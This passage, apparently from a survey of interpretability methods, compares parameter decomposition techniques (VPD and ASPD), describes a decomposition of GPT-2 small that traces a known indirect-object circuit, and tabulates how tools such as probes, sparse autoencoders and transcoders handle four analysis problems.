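VPD was near chance on the two larger models. The test may be a little unfair to VPD, because Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the matrices of their model together.

ASPD scales better partly because it learns from the output of the matrix it is decomposing, so training doesn't require backpropagating through the rest of the network. It also ties each component to a sparse feature in the activations. But ASPD doesn't require that unneeded components be removable in any combination, so it loses VPD's protection against backups.

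The largest decomposition by Cao and colleagues covers all 72 matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small, with 442,368 components. To find links between components, they scored pairs by how often both were active and how closely the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads. They tested this on sentences like "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave a book to", where the next word should be "Ann". In line with earlier work, they found components that detect the repeated name and feed into a later head that helps the model avoid it. Removing one pair of components in that head strongly reduced its attention to the repeated name.

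This result is promising for tracing algorithms across layers, but researchers had already worked out this circuit. Nobody has yet used parameter decomposition to find an unknown search or plan in a large language model.

The next table gives a rough judgment of how each tool copes with the four problems.

| Tool | Unfamiliar format | Algorithm in the links between layers | Backups | Unknown intermediate result |
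|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Poor, especially in early layers | Not covered | Not tested | Some help if the result is a single token |
| Probe | Good with labeled examples | Not covered | Not tested | Poor, because it needs labels |
| Activation patching and ablation | Good, because they need no decoding | Good if they target connections | Poor for one component at a time | Some help in locating a result, little in identifying it |
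| Sparse autoencoder | Good unless the result is in the error | Not covered | Not tested | Good, because it needs no labels |
| Crosscoder | Good unless the result is in the error | Weak, because it lists features and not steps | Might combine copies into one feature | Good, because it needs no labels |
| Cross-layer transcoder with attribution graph | Good unless the result is in the error | Good, but may merge two steps | Can show parallel routes | Good, because it needs no labels |
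| VPD | Good in a small model, near chance in larger ones | Partial, through attribution graphs | Best of these tools, but incomplete | Good, because it needs no labels |
| ASPD | Good on single matrices of larger models | Partial, through scores for pairs of components | Not tested | Good, because it needs no labels |
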